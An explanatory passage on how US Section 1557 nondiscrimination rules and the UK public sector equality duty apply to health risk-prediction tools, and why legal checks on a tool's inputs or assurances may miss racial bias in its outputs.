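In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and certain other characteristics in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include predictive analytics, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The health department confirmed in June 2026 that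 the other provisions "remain in force" (Federal Register, 2026), so the ban on racial discrimination through these tools still applied.

The rule requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose *inputs* measure race or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It is not mainly about representative data or labels. The US care-management algorithm did not use race, so a hospital could do this search and miss the algorithm. The general ban on discrimination might still apply to the algorithm's effects, but someone would have to discover those effects first.

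In the United Kingdom, the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including NHS bodies, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers how they carry out their work, so it applies when a board chooses a risk tool, sets a threshold or decides what to offer people below it. It does not specifically mention representative data or labels.

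In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a Welsh police force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. An NHS board that relied entirely on a supplier's assurances could probably face a similar challenge. But the duty requires only proper consideration, and does not prescribe a result or the evidence a board must use. A board could carefully check its tool for each ethnic group against recorded admissions alone and still not discover that the tool ranks one group too low for how ill its members are.
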